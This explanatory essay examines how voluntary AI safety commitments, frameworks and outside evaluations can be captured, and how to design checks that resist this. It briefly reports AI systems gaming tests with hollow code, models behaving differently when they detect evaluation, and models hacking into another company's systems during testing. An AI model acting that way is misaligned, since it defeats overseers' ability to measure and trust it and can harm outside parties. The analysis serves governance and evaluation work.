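# How AI safety commitments and outside evaluations are captured, and how to design evaluations that resist it

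## Voluntary commitments, outside evaluations and what capture means

Companies that develop advanced AI make public promises about safety and let outside organisations test their models, mostly without being legally required to do either. Customers, governments and the public rely on these promises and tests so that they don't have to take a developer's word that its products are safe. Capture is the process by which such a check comes to serve the company it is meant to check, whether or not anyone intends it.

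### Frameworks, tests and audits

Corvane, an invented developer used here to illustrate the main terms, has trained a new chatbot and wants to release it. Its safety framework, a policy on its website, states which risks the company tests for and what it will do if a test turns out badly. One of the framework's thresholds is the point at which the chatbot could give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. Corvane promises stronger safeguards before it releases any model past that point. To find out how close the chatbot is to the threshold, Corvane's staff run a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. This one has 500 questions on laboratory technique. Corvane also asks a university group to run its own tests, which is called a third-party evaluation. On release day, Corvane publishes a system card, a report on the tests and safeguards.

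*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, verification and auditing, which people often confuse. An evaluation measures a property of a model or a company. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit systematically examines a company's records, technology and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. The university group that scores the chatbot on 500 questions has evaluated it. Someone who inspects Corvane's logs to confirm that the tested model is the one on sale has verified a claim. An auditor would do both, and would also ask who approved the release and whether they followed the framework. A reader can easily mistake a favourable evaluation of one model for a favourable audit of the company behind it.

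### The main promises since 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* include internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a published report on each significant new model. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text does not state how red-team results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

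Safety frameworks address that gap by setting thresholds that link test results to actions. The first appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison that the nonprofit evaluator METR updated in December 2025. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a framework. The text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the document archive AGORA reproduces, commits them to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme case, they would neither develop nor deploy a model whose risks they could not bring below those thresholds. More organisations had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its version of the text (2024).

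METR had counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Some frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. The latest commitment is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

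### The parts of accountability

All these promises offer accountability, a word that people use loosely for almost any kind of good conduct. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defined it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, and Bovens gives voluntary audits as an example, so a voluntary promise can start a real accountability relationship. But the actor must feel obliged to come forward, rather than free to give whatever account it likes.

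Corvane's arrangements would look much the same from outside if any one of these parts were missing. Without the account, Corvane would still publish a system card, but it would fill the card with tests the chatbot passed and not explain the one it failed. This is where Bovens draws the line between giving an account and propaganda.

Now suppose Corvane publishes every result but addresses it to nobody in particular. This is transparency, which Bovens regards as necessary but not sufficient for accountability, because no specific forum has to scrutinise the results. The Seoul text has this weakness. Under the heading of accountability, companies commit to internal governance frameworks with roles, responsibilities and resources. They also commit to explaining how, "if at all", outsiders take part. A developer could meet both commitments with a committee of its own employees.

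A forum can be closed to the people who rely on it. In August 2026 leading developers agreed to a voluntary scheme under which they can hand a model to the US government for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration does not plan to publish the rules. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the rules did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the terms that decide which models the scheme covers. Officials may well question developers hard under this scheme, but the public cannot tell whether they do.

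A contract can stop an evaluator from giving its own judgement. Corvane's university group might run every test it wanted and then find that it needs Corvane's permission to publish a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences or only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens sides with those who think the possibility of sanctions is essential, because it separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The forum need not use the sanction, and another body may be the one to impose it. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Similarly, an AI evaluator with no power to punish can still matter if a regulator, an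 insurer or a large customer acts on its findings. The accord of September 2026 sets no penalties and no enforcement mechanism, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), and it leaves open who chooses the auditors. That leaves bad publicity, which Bovens counts as a consequence, though a company can often wait for it to pass.

### Capture, breach, error and fraud

The idea of capture comes from the study of government regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition, which covers any way in which special interests shape state intervention. It also lists conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows much more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in few hands. AI meets all three, and they affect a small private evaluator at least as much as a government agency. Capture "need not be a corrupt"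 process, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

This makes capture harder to recognise than the other ways a check can fail. If Corvane promises outside red-teaming for every major release and skips it once, that is non-compliance, and the promise still works as a check because anyone can compare it with what Corvane did. Suppose instead that Corvane rewrites the promise to cover only "models that pose new risks" and decides for itself which models those are. It can then comply perfectly, with no breach for anyone to identify, even though the promise no longer constrains it.

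A tester can also make an honest error, such as misconfiguring software so that it cuts off half the chatbot's answers, and so underestimate what the chatbot can do. Honest errors should sometimes help Corvane and sometimes hurt it, and people correct them once they notice. If the errors keep favouring Corvane, or people recheck only the ones that hurt it, there is reason to suspect capture even if each error was innocent.

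Fraud requires a statement that somebody knows to be false, such as an invented score, but capture does not. Every figure in Corvane's system card may be true, even though Corvane helped to write the test, chose the week in which the evaluators ran it and will soon decide whether to hire them again. An investigator who looks only for lies would then find nothing wrong. Fraud and capture do overlap, though. If a company breaks the same promise every year and nobody remarks on it, the people responsible for checking have probably stopped doing so.

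### Goodhart's law

Much capture works through numbers, and Goodhart's law is the standard account of how numbers fail under pressure. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control purposes. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

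*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) shows that the term "Goodhart's law" covers several different mechanisms. It distinguishes a goal G, such as how safe a model really is, from a measure M that an evaluator can observe. The evaluator cannot see G, so it accepts every model for which M ≥ c, where c is a cutoff. M can then diverge from G in four ways.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only that the measure be noisy. If M = G + noise, choosing the highest M selects for luck as well as real quality. Suppose Corvane scores twenty versions of its chatbot on a safety benchmark and keeps the best. If real differences and random noise each account for half the variance in the scores, and both are normally distributed, a version that scores ten points above average is expected to be only five points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect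 unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it may also be the easiest to handle, because an evaluator who knows roughly how noisy the test is can discount the winning score.

In the *extremal* variant, M tracks G over the ordinary range but not at the far end. Programs that people write in the usual way tend to work better the more automatic tests they pass. An AI agent under strong pressure to pass can write programs well outside that range. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) places 2,243 recorded runs in this class, all with hollow implementations, code that satisfies the checker without doing the job. M tends to stop tracking G abruptly, so past experience with M gives little warning.

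*Causal* Goodhart arises when M and G are correlated for some other reason, and somebody raises M directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so an automatic grader may learn to reward length, and a chatbot trained against that grader will produce longer answers that are no better. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classroom example, a teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking skills may raise their marks on two related tests, but a mark on one test is then likely to be a weaker guide to the mark on the other. Evaluators should therefore be cautious about taking reassurance from agreement between two benchmarks.

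In the *adversarial* variant, a second party with its own goals knows the measure and acts on that knowledge. It can use any of the other three mechanisms. In most fields this party is a person or a company, but in AI it can also be the model under test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside in 2022 because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies. By 2026, some models could distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio and covered in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

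The amount of damage depends on the kind of error in the measure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur (the tail of the gap's distribution). For a benchmark designer, the practical worry is a rare trick that earns full marks, because the top-ranked models may be the ones that found it.

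### Useful adaptation and gaming

Developers should adapt to evaluations, since a check that changed nobody's behaviour would be wasted effort. A score that rises after an evaluation may therefore mean that the evaluation worked, so not every response to a test should be treated as suspect. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-deployment tests in which two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues that developers addressed before release. They add that a developer who expects an outside review may invest in safeguards earlier. Bovens likewise counts prevention and anticipation among the purposes of accountability.

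Evaluators can separate the two cases by checking whether the improvement extends beyond the original test. Suppose outside testers try 100 prompts on Corvane's chatbot and 30 produce dangerous instructions. Corvane retrains the model, and the number falls to 2 on the same 100 prompts. The testers then write 100 new prompts of the same kind and difficulty and keep them from Corvane. If 5 of the new prompts succeed, the chatbot is safer, but if 28 succeed, the better score is gaming, because Corvane has only trained the chatbot to resist the old prompts.

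Real results will rarely be so clear. Some gap between old and new prompts is normal even for an honest developer, because of the regressional effect, so testers should compare Corvane's gap with those of other companies on the same material. A narrow repair is also legitimate if Corvane describes it as narrow. Closing one security hole is useful, and it becomes gaming only when the company presents the result as general security. New prompts will not expose a model that recognises when it is being tested, so evaluators also need evidence from ordinary use.

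The same question applies to promises. Corvane may guard its public chatbot carefully while its engineers use a stronger, unreleased model with no safeguards. Nolan notes that many governance proposals have overlooked such internal use.

Gaming is only one route to capture, and a company with perfectly honest scores can take others. In Corvane's case capture could enter through:

- the wording of the promise, if nobody can establish whether Corvane has kept it;
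- later revisions that ask less of the company, for example by softening a pledge to pause;
- the choice of measure, if a gain in general capability passes for a gain in safety;
- test questions that find their way into the training data;
- Corvane's choice of which models and scores to show;
- limits on the evaluator's access, time and right to publish;
- the evaluator's dependence on Corvane for income;
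- the lack of any consequence when Corvane breaks a promise or fails a test.

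## Checking whether a voluntary commitment binds

A promise constrains a company only if the company might realistically do something that would break it. A reader can check this by asking the same seven questions about each clause of the promise and answering them from its wording alone. Suppose Corvane's safety framework contains this sentence: "We are committed to appropriate external testing of our most capable models before deployment."

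- Who must act? "We" might mean Corvane, its parent company or the subsidiary that trains the models. A binding clause identifies the legal entity and an officer who answers for it.
- What must they do? A two-month examination is external testing, and so is an afternoon with a friendly consultant. The clause needs a minimum amount of time and access, and a description of the evidence that would prove Corvane had provided it.
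- What triggers the duty? Corvane decides which of its models are "most capable". Outsiders can tell when a duty applies if it covers, for example, every model on sale.
- By when? "Before deployment" is a proper deadline for a public release, but Corvane's own engineers might use the model for a year before that.
- Who verifies it? Nobody, so the public has only Corvane's word.
- What follows a breach? Nothing.
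- Who may amend it? Corvane can, tonight, by editing its website.

The next step is to work out the least the company could do to satisfy every word of the commitment, and compare that with what it did before making the promise. If Corvane already paid a consultant to spend an afternoon with each new model, it can claim full compliance without changing anything.

A stricter clause might run as follows. Corvane Ltd will give an evaluator from a published list at least 20 working days with each new model before any customer uses it. The evaluator will state publicly whether it got that time, and Corvane will withhold the model until the evaluator has made that statement. Corvane will announce any change to this clause 90 days ahead, and no change will apply to a model already under test. Corvane could still break this promise, but two independent readers would agree on whether it had.

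US government negotiators work to a similar standard. When the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States for security risks makes an agreement with a company, the agreement must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the committee, explains this requirement in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

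A precise period such as 20 days may be too long for a minor update and too short for a new kind of model. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) accept that some discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain. A company can keep that discretion and still bind itself if the clause lets it depart from the 20 days only when it publishes its reasons.

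### Complying without changing anything

The White House commitments of 2023 were loose about which models they covered. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compare two versions of the wording. The July 2023 version covered only models "overall more powerful" than the industry's current best, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples, so a new model exactly as powerful as GPT-4 was not covered. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which brought in companies that were still catching up. Neither version covered a smaller, cheaper model that might reach far more people, and neither explained how to measure overall power.

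The verbs in a commitment can be as vague as its triggers. The 2023 signatories "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and a company could reasonably claim to have done so after hiring two people or two hundred. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from the text whether a company has done enough. They recommend that each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show completion.

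Safety frameworks are longer and more technical, but Stelling and colleagues found the same problem at the points that matter most. Most of the twelve companies they studied use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its word even if it never considers one. Several companies measure their risk against their competitors' risk, so they could all become riskier together without any of them breaking a promise. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying which ones, so outsiders have nothing to assess until the danger is close.

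### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord of 29 September 2026 fits on one page, and Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces most of it. President Trump signed it with the heads of five companies, Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and xAI's Elon Musk, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It describes four layers of controls and audits for each company:

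- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways";
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
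- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The wording on hacking follows several recent incidents. In July, OpenAI revealed that during internal testing its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, Google and Meta have since disclosed incidents too, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

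| Question | What the accord contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Companies that train and deploy "frontier models"; six signed | Which models are frontier models; which officer answers for compliance |
| What must they do? | Set up the four layers | What makes a control "robust"; how much testing is enough |
| What triggers it? | Training and deployment | Which test result would oblige a company to delay or withdraw a model |
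| By when? | No date | When each layer must exist; how often audits take place |
| Who verifies it? | An outside auditor or evaluator, reporting to the board committee | Who picks the auditor; what qualifies it; what the public sees |
| What follows a breach? | A duty to fix problems in the controls | Any penalty for a company that ignores the accord |
| Who may amend it? | Companies "will meet regularly" to set standards | Whether anyone else has a say, or any warning |

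The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, which may not be a promise at all. Martin observes that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could ever show them to be false. In the firmer closing lines, the signatories add that each of their companies is committed to carrying out the controls and audits. A company that refused to appoint an auditor would therefore have broken its word, but because the text sets no date, it could say for years that it was about to appoint one.

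By default, the company chooses its auditor. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that it neither defines independence nor sets a rule on conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but anyone can check her points against the accord's text.

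The standard of judgement is weaker still, because the outside assessor has to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose Corvane sets up a monitor to catch its models breaking into other people's computers, and configures it to review one session in fifty because reviewing more would be expensive. An honest and fully independent auditor could confirm that rate and report that the monitor is operating as intended. The accord does not require the auditor to ask whether one in fifty is enough. The companies being assessed will also set further standards at their regular meetings.

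The findings then go to a committee of the company's own board. Nobody has to publish them or send them to a government agency. Trump told reporters that the companies are "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the accord does not require any company to show its audit to a rival.

Although the accord sets no penalty, a breach might still have legal consequences. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, points to the Federal Trade Commission's authority over deceptive trade practices. The commission can treat a company's public promise as deceptive if the company does not keep it, but the promise would have to be specific enough for a breach to be clear. A company with no outside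 assessor or no board committee might be vulnerable, while one with weak controls could argue indefinitely about the meaning of "robust".

Two large developers, Amazon and Microsoft, are not among the six signatories. Both signed the 2023 commitments, and Common Dreams reports that Amazon's founder and representatives of Microsoft attended the September meeting.

### Supporters and critics of the accord

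Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). People with less at stake partly agree. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* singles out the external audit because it applies to AI a principle familiar from finance and healthcare, that managers should not be the only judges of whether their own controls work. Detailed technical rules might also go out of date quickly, which favours a structure that can outlast them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but one that leaves other questions unanswered. Bill Wright of the data-storage company Everpure also likes the structure, but told MeriTalk, for *Trump's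 AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, that auditors would need records of how models were trained, how they changed and what they did in use. The accord does not give auditors a right to see those records.

Critics focus on who defines the terms. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objects that AI companies can define safety for themselves and face no consequences for breaches, as Nautilus reports in *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The governance researcher Luiza Jarovsky adds that nobody has defined "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or proposed a way to measure them. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still set the scope and scale of their own oversight.

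The two camps largely agree on what the accord says but disagree about whether companies have a reason to do a good job of filling in the details it leaves open. Mehta thinks they do, because a sceptical public will use AI more readily if it trusts the product, and because many people inside the companies are worried. Martin thinks the accord does not change commercial incentives, and that companies will move money and computing power into safety only if that is as profitable as making models more capable. Desai's point about uneven assessments counts against Mehta. If customers cannot tell a demanding audit from a lenient one, both produce the same trust, and the lenient one costs less. The critics therefore have the stronger argument about the accord as it stands, although a later law could build on its structure.

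### Measuring compliance from public documents

To find out whether companies kept their 2023 promises, Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. The researchers searched the published documents of all sixteen signatories up to 31 December 2024, by hand and with an AI search tool. They then scored each company on each indicator, giving a point where they found enough evidence, for a total of 480 scores.

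In the published version of the study, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

The sixteen companies scored lowest, averaging 17%, on the security of model weights, the files that hold a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. With three indicators per company, they could have earned 48 points in total. They earned eight, and eleven companies earned none. They averaged 34% on third-party reporting, which covers rewards for outsiders who find flaws.

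These scores can make a company look worse than it is. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. A company may guard its weights well but not publish how, because a description could help a thief. It also may not be free to disclose what it has told a government. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Some signatories do little model development and had few weights to protect, which is why Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to a company's role.

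The scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues used only what companies released about themselves and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company controls its own score. But a company whose practice contradicts its website still gets credit for what the website says, and a company could raise its score just by publishing more web pages.

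An auditor with inside access could estimate both kinds of error with little effort by checking random samples of the points and the zeros. If 3 of 20 sampled points had no practice behind them, and 8 of 20 sampled zeros were given where a practice did exist, readers would know roughly how far to trust the other 440 scores. Companies would happily help check the zeros, but checking only those could only raise the average.

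The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because they required signatories to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. An outsider can see that a document is missing without access to the company. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, set up a public tracker that grades signatories on whether they published a framework and how well it matches the Seoul text. In May 2025 the group also pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for replacing a draft framework with a final one. METR counted twelve frameworks in December 2025, so at least four of the original sixteen signatories still had none ten months after the deadline. But a company can meet a publication deadline with a document that commits it to very little.

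Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined that possibility in December 2025. They graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 scores, they published the supporting quotation and their reasoning so that others could dispute it. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

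Those figures depend heavily on the criteria used. Stelling and colleagues adapted theirs from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of experience, through an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the grading study. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Comparing AI companies with each other is more telling, because a company can't easily argue that a measure is impossible when a competitor has already committed to it. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where that company would score 75% and the median company scores 20%.

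On governance, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit. If the signatories of the 2026 accord actually set up internal teams and board committees with the power to force repairs, some of them will go beyond what they had put in writing a year earlier.

A framework can also be better or worse than the company behind it. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a careless company with a well-drafted document scores well. Their results need to be read alongside those of Wang and colleagues, because a company could score 100% for compliance with a vague text that required nothing new. The wording of frameworks matters more now that California can fine a developer for breaking its own, although companies can still rewrite them.

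### Did the commitments cause the change?

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reasonably reply to these scores that company practice has improved since 2023, when few companies published anything about dangerous capabilities. The largest ones now routinely invite outsiders to attack their models and publish frameworks with thresholds. Wang and colleagues themselves note that voluntary measures let companies try out different approaches and harmonise them across countries. Lawmakers could then build on these measures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 both require frameworks, which companies had already learned to write.

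The evidence that the commitments caused the change in red-teaming is weak. OpenAI published an account of outside experts' attacks on GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House announced the commitments. Wang and colleagues searched documents from the beginning of 2023 onward, so a company could earn a point for something it was already doing before it signed. They scored the signatories at a single date and had no comparison group of companies that hadn't signed. Earlier signatories scored higher than later ones, but the White House had started with the leading developers, which had the most staff and public attention and might have done the same work anyway.

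Companies signed at three different times, in July 2023, September 2023 and July 2024, which makes a better test possible. Researchers could use the documents to date each practice and check whether companies tended to start it soon after signing, while those that had not yet signed did not change. They could also include similar developers that never signed as a comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy for future commitments: each company would report after six months on what it had done and which of those actions it would not have taken without the commitment.

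The evidence for the Seoul commitments is stronger. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their frameworks within days of one another in February 2025, the month of the deadline, and it is hard to think of another reason for three competitors to do so. The three companies very probably published when they did because of the commitments. Seoul cannot explain the frameworks that existed before the summit, and the timing is no evidence that the companies' engineers worked any differently afterwards.

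The effect of voluntary commitments on law is harder to judge. Legislators borrowed the framework from industry, but a voluntary promise can also give them a reason to wait. The 2026 signatories write that it may make sense to turn their four layers into law "over time", and Mehta does not expect that to happen soon. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, reads the accord as an agreement not to be regulated.

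Crediting the accord with later changes raises the same timing problem. Nautilus reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, about two weeks before the signing. Their arrival at OpenAI would therefore be weak evidence that the accord had an effect. A new board committee at a company that had never proposed one would be better evidence.

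## Tracking how commitments are weakened after they are made

A company can escape even a precise promise by changing the text. Companies can have good reasons to revise their frameworks, because the technology changes every few months, and some revisions add duties. To tell whether a revision weakens or strengthens the commitments, a reader has to compare the two versions duty by duty.

### How to compare two versions

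The comparison should start from the old text, because someone who reads only the new one can easily miss what was removed. Suppose Corvane's framework used to say: "If a model crosses the biological-weapons threshold before our safeguards are ready, we will pause its training and inform the government within ten days." The new version reads: "If a model crosses the threshold, our leadership may pause training where it considers this appropriate, taking account of industry practice." "Will" has become "may", and executives can now decide whether a pause is appropriate and cite competitors' behaviour as a reason not to pause. Corvane has also dropped the duty to inform the government, which a reader could not tell from the new sentence alone.

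A reader can catch such losses by listing every duty in the old version, with its trigger, its deadline and the person who decides, and noting whether the new version keeps, changes or drops it. Definitions and footnotes belong on the list too, because Corvane could weaken twenty duties at once, without changing their wording, by raising the threshold that triggers them.

The reader can then apply both versions to the same hypothetical case. Suppose the chatbot has crossed the threshold and its filters will take another month to finish. Corvane must stop training under the old text but can continue under the new one, a difference that a count of edits would not reveal.

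It also helps to put revisions, test results and releases on one timeline. If Corvane edits a standard a week before it launches a model, it may have found that it could not meet the standard, or its staff may have noticed a badly drafted clause only when they first had to apply it. The company's stated reason is some evidence, but the reader should also check whether the launch would have violated the old wording.

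### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and keeps the old versions online, so the revisions are easy to trace. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that a model needed once it crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model, and planned ASL-4 security to stop states. Version 3.0 of the policy (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026.

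| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "we will pause training until" ASL-3 security is in place | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or to match rivals if all of them have strong safeguards |
| Security against theft by states | A requirement for models that dramatically speed up AI research | A recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
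| Lower threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | None |
| Telling the US government | A duty whenever a model needs more than ASL-2 | No such duty |
| Rehearsing a pause | Procedures and exercises | No such duty |
| Public reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports at each release | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing overall risk |
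| Publishing amendments | "before any changes take effect" | "prior to or on" the date they take effect |

Anthropic describes the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent.

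Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the rewrite weakened only protections for future models, and that Anthropic still commits to the ASL-3 safeguards it already uses, whatever its rivals do. The old pause commitment was also less firm than its reputation suggested. It was explicit only for ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had in place by 2026. For higher levels, readers had to infer a pause from the broader promise not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Even the 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, described its levels as "implicitly" requiring a pause.

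That broader promise had an exception for competitors, which Anthropic widened over time. In 2023, according to Williams and Freund, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In version 2.2 this exception was a footnote to a paragraph on policy changes. Version 3.0 moves it to the main text and makes weaker safeguards the default. Anthropic will now add more if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them.

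Executives also gained discretion, which a search for changed verbs would miss. In both versions the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination". Under version 2.2 they determined whether Anthropic had met a described set of safeguards, but under version 3.0 they determine whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the company explains whether the benefits justify the risks, which is a much more open question. Anthropic did add a check for the most doubtful cases. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in the company's governance, must both approve the report if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose.

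Some smaller revisions deserve as much attention. Anthropic (2026) records in its public change log that it once completed its tests three days after a three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covered, and Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders. By its own definition, these included any employee with lasting access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic's reason was that the main danger at this level comes from large numbers of people misusing a model, so a few employees capable of theft would hardly add to it. The argument is coherent, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, eight days after the change, and therefore never had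 to show that the model met the earlier wording.

### One threshold, reworded three times in a year

A timeline is most useful for Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which had two levels in version 2.2. A model reached the lower level if it could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but wrote that ruling that level out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the lower level and defined the higher one as a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not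 in researchers' productivity. In the change log entry for the April revisions, Anthropic called them "mostly clarificatory" but also mentioned "some substantive changes".

The third rewording came on 8 July, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed steady because other sources of progress were drying up. It reasoned that a steady trend may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement.

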